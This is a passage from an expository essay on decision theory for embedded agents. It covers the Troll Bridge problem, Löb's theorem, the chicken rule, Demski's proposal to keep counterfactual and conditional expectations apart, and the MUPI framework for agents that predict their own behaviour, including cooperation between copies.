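A causal decision theorist might answer that the agent would refuse the first sale if she foresaw the second, or that people shouldn't bet on choices they are still making. The argument also requires her to assign each act a nonzero probability, because a bet conditional on an act she was certain not to perform would never take effect.

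### Troll Bridge

*Troll Bridge*, a forum post that credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, describes a problem that keeps Demski from simply recommending EDT. An agent wants to cross a bridge. Crossing safely is worth 10, staying off the bridge 0, and dying in an explosion −10. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason".

In the simplest version, the troll blows up the bridge under the crossing agent only if Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. The agent uses that system to look for proofs of statements like "if I cross, I get 10", and performs the act with the highest utility it can prove. An agent of this kind avoids the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem, but here it reasons as follows:

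1. Suppose that I cross.
2. Suppose also that I can prove that crossing yields −10.
3. I cross only if I have proved that crossing yields something at least as good as staying, so I must also have proved that it yields 10 or 0.
4. These results contradict each other, so arithmetic is inconsistent.
5. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and I get −10.
6. So if I can prove that crossing yields −10, then crossing does yield −10.
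7. By Löb's theorem, I can drop the condition. Crossing yields −10.
8. Staying yields 0, so I stay.

Like the spurious proof, this argument is circular but valid. The agent's decision to stay is reasonable, since it acts only on proofs and a consistent system can't prove its own consistency. But its certainty that the bridge would have exploded is odd. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives an earlier, purely mathematical version, in which one act always yields 5 and the other yields 10 if arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The post argues that we should trust our intuition that the bad result isn't a real consequence of the second act.

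#### Agents that weigh risks

A reader of the post, Andrew Jacob Sauer, objected that an agent that is uncertain about logic doesn't need a proof to cross. It might estimate a 99% chance that crossing yields 10 and a 1% chance that it yields −10. Crossing would then be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8, so the agent should cross.

*Troll Bridge* includes a version for agents that use probabilities. These agents follow the *chicken rule*, which makes them immediately perform any act they are certain they won't perform. The rule prevents spurious proofs by stopping a consistent agent from proving what it will do. In this version, the troll blows up the bridge if the chicken rule makes the agent cross.

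If the agent had proved that crossing yields −10, only the chicken rule could make it cross, and the troll would then blow up the bridge. A proof that crossing yields −10 would therefore make crossing yield −10, so by Löb's theorem the agent can again prove that it does. Once the agent finds this proof, its estimate for crossing drops from 9.8 to −10. The same argument works however small the loss, so the agent would give up a likely gain of 10 to avoid losing 0.000001 in an explosion.

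Experience doesn't reliably help either. A logical inductor that sometimes explores at random might cross safely for a long time, earning 10 each time, then find the proof and never cross again. A typical reinforcement learning agent, which learns from rewards without proving anything, can cross if it starts with high enough expectations.

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a dilemma for an agent that sees a proof of what it will do. The agent is vulnerable to spurious proofs if it acts as such proofs predict, and to Troll Bridge if it is willing to defy them, as the chicken rule requires.

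#### Whether the agent is being foolish

One reader thought the agent's reasoning was sane. If the agent crossed, it must have proved that crossing was safe. It would then have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. The post's author replied that a chess player considering a move shouldn't think, "I'd have to be mad to play that, so I would lose the rest of the game," because she has to work out the move's consequences before she can tell whether playing it would be mad.

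The case resembles the smoking lesion. A hidden defect makes the agent more likely to cross and also causes the explosion, so the agent treats crossing as a sign of the defect and does not cross. Like EDT, the proof-based agent adds the assumption that it takes an act to what it already knows and works out what follows.

### Keeping the two estimates apart

Demski wants counterfactual and conditional expectations to agree in every real situation, but he doesn't want the agent to calculate one from the other. They can then differ inside a hypothetical. Suppose that both estimates for crossing are 10 and both for staying are 0. The agent's reasoning now fails at an early step:

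1. Suppose that the agent has proved that crossing yields −10.
2. Its conditional expectation for crossing falls to −10, but its counterfactual expectation can stay at 10.
3. It chooses by the counterfactual expectation, so it crosses because crossing looks good.
4. That isn't a dumb reason, so the troll leaves the bridge alone and the agent gets 10.
5. The proof therefore wouldn't make itself true, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

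Since the agent never finds the proof, its conditional expectation also stays at 10. The two estimates differ only in a situation that doesn't arise, so a bookmaker can't exploit the difference.

A troll could instead blow up the bridge whenever the two estimates differed. Demski answers that this troll would punish every agent that doesn't decide as EDT does, and that EDT agents don't cross anyway. No agent could cross safely, so not crossing would no longer be a mistake.

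#### What the agent has to learn

The estimates agree in this example only because Demski chose them that way. He wants a rule that brings them together through experience, and he tests the idea on a repeated Newcomb's problem with $1 in the small box, up to $10 in the large one, and a perfect predictor. An agent might consider two hypotheses. On the *physical* hypothesis, her act doesn't affect the large box. On the *logical* hypothesis, the prediction matches whatever she does. If she is 50% likely to take one box, they predict different payoffs:

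| | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Physical hypothesis | $5 | $6 |
| Logical hypothesis | $10 | $1 |
| What she would receive | $10 | $1 |

She may never learn to trust the logical hypothesis, even though it is right about whichever act she performs, because she never sees what the other act would have paid. Suppose she takes one box and finds $10. The physical hypothesis implies that taking both would have paid $11, and she can go on believing this forever.

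She could avoid this by using conditional bets, which she cancels if she doesn't perform the act. Only the predictions about her actual act would count, and the physical hypothesis would lose money. But in a logical inductor, the prices of the usual conditional bets change when someone proves that an act has a certain result, which makes the agent vulnerable to Troll Bridge again. Demski therefore needs conditional bets whose prices change in response to observed results but not to such proofs, and he hasn't constructed them.

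He also does not prove that the two estimates would converge, that the agent would explore enough to learn, or that it would want its successors to reason in the same way. He calls the essay a "brain-dump". Its main achievement is to identify a combination of properties that would let a rule avoid both the Dutch book and the troll, if any rule has them.

### An agent that predicts itself

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) presents MUPI, a more complete mathematical framework for agents that learn about themselves. Most learning agents treat their environment as unknown and their own behaviour as separate from it. A MUPI agent considers many possible *universes*, each a program that generates both her actions and everything she observes. She doesn't know which universe she is in, so she doesn't know exactly how she will behave.

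To choose an act, she goes through these steps:

1. *Weigh.* She gives each universe a weight, with higher weights for simpler programs.
2. *Imagine acting.* For an act *a*, she multiplies each universe's weight by the probability that the agent in it would do *a* after the history she has seen. She then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. *Predict.* She uses the new weights to average the universes' predictions about what she would observe and earn.
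4. *Choose.* She repeats steps 2 and 3 for every act and every later choice she can foresee, and takes the act with the highest expected reward.
5. *Learn.* She updates the weights on her act and on what she then observes.

In step 2, a MUPI agent treats her own act as evidence about the world. An agent that separates itself from its environment skips this step and updates its beliefs about the environment only on its observations. If a MUPI agent's initial beliefs about her own behaviour are independent of her beliefs about everything else, she behaves exactly like such an agent. The two can therefore differ only if her beliefs are *coupled*, so that her behaviour gives her information about the rest of the universe.

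#### How copies come to cooperate

Meulemans and colleagues show how this leads to cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator 0. The players are identical, but neither knows this, and each cares only about the current round.

Let *c* be a player's confidence that the other player is an exact copy of her. If the other player is not an exact copy, she assumes that they cooperate with probability *q*, independently of what she does.

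- Cooperating: 2*c* + 2(1 − *c*)*q*
- Defecting: 1 + 2(1 − *c*)*q*

She therefore cooperates when *c* is above one half. Each round in which the players act alike makes it more likely that they are copies. The table uses invented numbers. The initial *c* is 10%, and a policy drawn from the player's initial beliefs has a 5% chance of always defecting. Otherwise, the policy's acts look like coin flips.

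| Round | Confidence that the other is a copy | Both players |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | Defect |
| 2 | 17% | Defect |
| 3 | 28% | Defect |
| 4 | 40% | Defect |
| 5 | 50.4% | Cooperate |

They then cooperate forever. But if the chance of drawing a policy that always defects is 20% instead of 5%, a long run of mutual defection is weaker evidence of copying. The players' confidence never rises above about 36%, so they defect forever.

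Cooperation therefore depends on the initial beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues argue that an agent should begin with a fairly high *c*, because a program for a universe with two identical agents is roughly half as long as one for a universe with two different agents of similar complexity. They also prove that if an agent uses a Solomonoff prior, a standard way of weighting programs by simplicity, her beliefs are always coupled to some degree, but not necessarily strongly enough for her to cooperate.

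The same reasoning can apply to the distant twin that function replacement couldn't handle. If a simple program generates both players, the agent's choice is evidence about the twin's choice.

### What the theorems establish

The main result concerns infinitely repeated games in which every player sees all past acts and knows her own payoffs. It makes two assumptions about each player's beliefs:

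- *Grain of truth.* She gives some weight to the universe she is actually in, including the way she and the other players reason.
- *Grain of uncertainty.* She gives every possible history of acts and observations a probability above zero, however small.

If each player also chooses the best policy by her own beliefs, then with probability arbitrarily close to 1, the players will eventually come arbitrarily close to a *subjective embedded equilibrium*. In such an equilibrium, each player's policy is best given her beliefs, including her beliefs about what her acts indicate about the others, and her predictions about what will actually happen are correct.

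If the players also start with identical beliefs, their behaviour approaches that of an *embedded equilibrium*, which requires them to agree on what a change in one player's behaviour would indicate about the others. Mutual cooperation between copies can be an embedded equilibrium, but it is not a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in game theory, in which each player treats the others' policies as fixed. The theorem doesn't guarantee that copies will cooperate, since the players who defect forever in the example above also satisfy it.

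The first assumption is very demanding because an agent's universe contains her own calculations, which depend on her beliefs. Adding the right universe to those beliefs can change how she acts and so make a different universe the right one. Meulemans and colleagues construct beliefs that avoid this problem, but they use a hypothetical oracle that no computer could run. All the agents must consult the same oracle, whose answers are made consistent in advance. They leave open how much of the result would hold for practical systems that only approximate the oracle.

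They argue for the comparison with FDT in their discussion but do not prove it. They say MUPI captures some of FDT's "core intuitions" without logical counterfactuals, because the agent acts as if her choice decided which universe she lives in. They also say MUPI is at its core a form of EDT. MUPI's treatment of copies supports both descriptions, since EDT and FDT agree about copies.

### The gene reader

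The two theories disagree about the predictor who reads the agent's genes, against whom EDT recommends taking one box and FDT recommends taking both.

A MUPI agent may never have met this predictor but know that 99% of people without the gene take one box. If she applies this statistic to herself, she will lack the gene in most of the universes where she takes one box. Imagining in step 2 that she takes one box then raises the chance of a full box to 99%, so she takes one box, as EDT recommends. Demski's rule gives the same answer if her conditional expectations include the correlation.

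Meulemans and colleagues are mainly interested in beliefs that are coupled because agents reason similarly, but they acknowledge in a footnote that beliefs can be coupled for other reasons. Their formula works the same way whatever the source of the coupling. They show that an agent who wrongly believes that her act *causes* the other player to copy it can learn to cooperate in much the same way. Unlike an FDT agent, a MUPI agent can use the fact that two things vary together without knowing why they do.

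#### Learning which predictor it is

Repeated play can bring her choices back into line with FDT's. Suppose she faces the same gene reader every day, and he reads the gene without error. Her genes don't change, so the opaque box is always full or always empty. Once she has seen inside it, she knows what it will contain tomorrow, and her choice gives her no new evidence about it. She then takes both boxes every day. If the predictor instead simulated her reasoning, she would find the opaque box full on days when she took only that box and empty on days when she took both, so she would keep taking one.

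She has no such opportunity if she chooses only once. She could still avoid EDT's verdict if she believed that agents who reason as she does choose the same way with or without the gene, because her choice would then be no evidence about her genes. This is close to the tickle defence of EDT, and it depends on how well she understands her own reasoning. In both cases, she treats the gene reader differently from the simulator because of her information, not because of her decision rule.

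Learning doesn't make an agent updateless. Once in town, a learning agent in Parfit's hitchhiker would still refuse to pay unless she expected some later benefit. Demski says that none of the theories he considers can handle counterfactual mugging, and he treats updatelessness as a separate problem. MUPI agents likewise choose using beliefs updated on everything they have seen.

### An act the agent never performs

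An agent can't learn from experience what accompanies an act she never performs, and she can't condition on an act she assigns probability zero.

The grain of uncertainty ensures that no act has zero probability. Including a universe in which everything happens at random, for example, is enough. But the agent's estimate for an act she has never tried then depends on whichever unlikely universes contain that act.

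Once an agent is certain of what she will do, even these small probabilities disappear. Meulemans and colleagues then define the missing estimate using a sequence of beliefs that give the act an ever smaller chance. Their example is a single prisoner's dilemma between copies who both cooperate. The table compares their sequence with another one, where *ε* is a probability that shrinks to zero.

| | Both cooperate | The alternative | Value of defecting |
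|---|---|---|---|
| Their sequence | 1 − *ε* | Both defect, with probability *ε* | 1 |
| Another sequence | 1 − *ε* | Only the agent defects, with probability *ε* | 3 |

Both sequences end in certainty that both players cooperate, which is worth 2 to each. The agent cooperates with the first sequence, but with the second she would rather defect, so mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium. She can't learn which sequence to use from anything that happens while both cooperate. She has to know what her defection would indicate about the other player, which is very close to what an FDT agent needs to know about a different output of her function. The advantage is that she can describe each possibility without a contradiction.

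#### Beliefs that prevent their own correction

Meulemans and colleagues prove that almost any behaviour can persist in a more general setting, where agents must also learn what rewards their actions bring. For any environment and any set of deterministic policies, there are beliefs that make those policies a subjective embedded equilibrium. For example, if an agent wrongly believes that any departure from her routine would be disastrous, she never departs from it and so never discovers her mistake.

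Treating acts as evidence can make this worse. The agent may fear a new act because performing it would suggest that she lives in a bad universe, even if she doesn't think the act would do any harm.

Curiosity helps somewhat, because both accounts allow an agent to give up some reward now if she expects to learn something useful. But an agent who is convinced that an experiment would be catastrophic won't try it, however curious she is. Forcing her to explore is also dangerous. Demski points out that an agent that eventually tries everything would press a button that destroys the world. He expects that any proof of successful learning would have to assume there are no such traps, or at least that the agent believes there are none.

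Exploration can also mislead her about predictors. Eisenstat imagined a predictor who puts $10 in the large box only when the agent takes one box as an experiment. She would earn $10 every time she tested one-boxing and nothing if she adopted it as her settled choice. She can't learn from her experiments alone whether she faces this predictor or an ordinary one, so she has to rely on the beliefs she started with.
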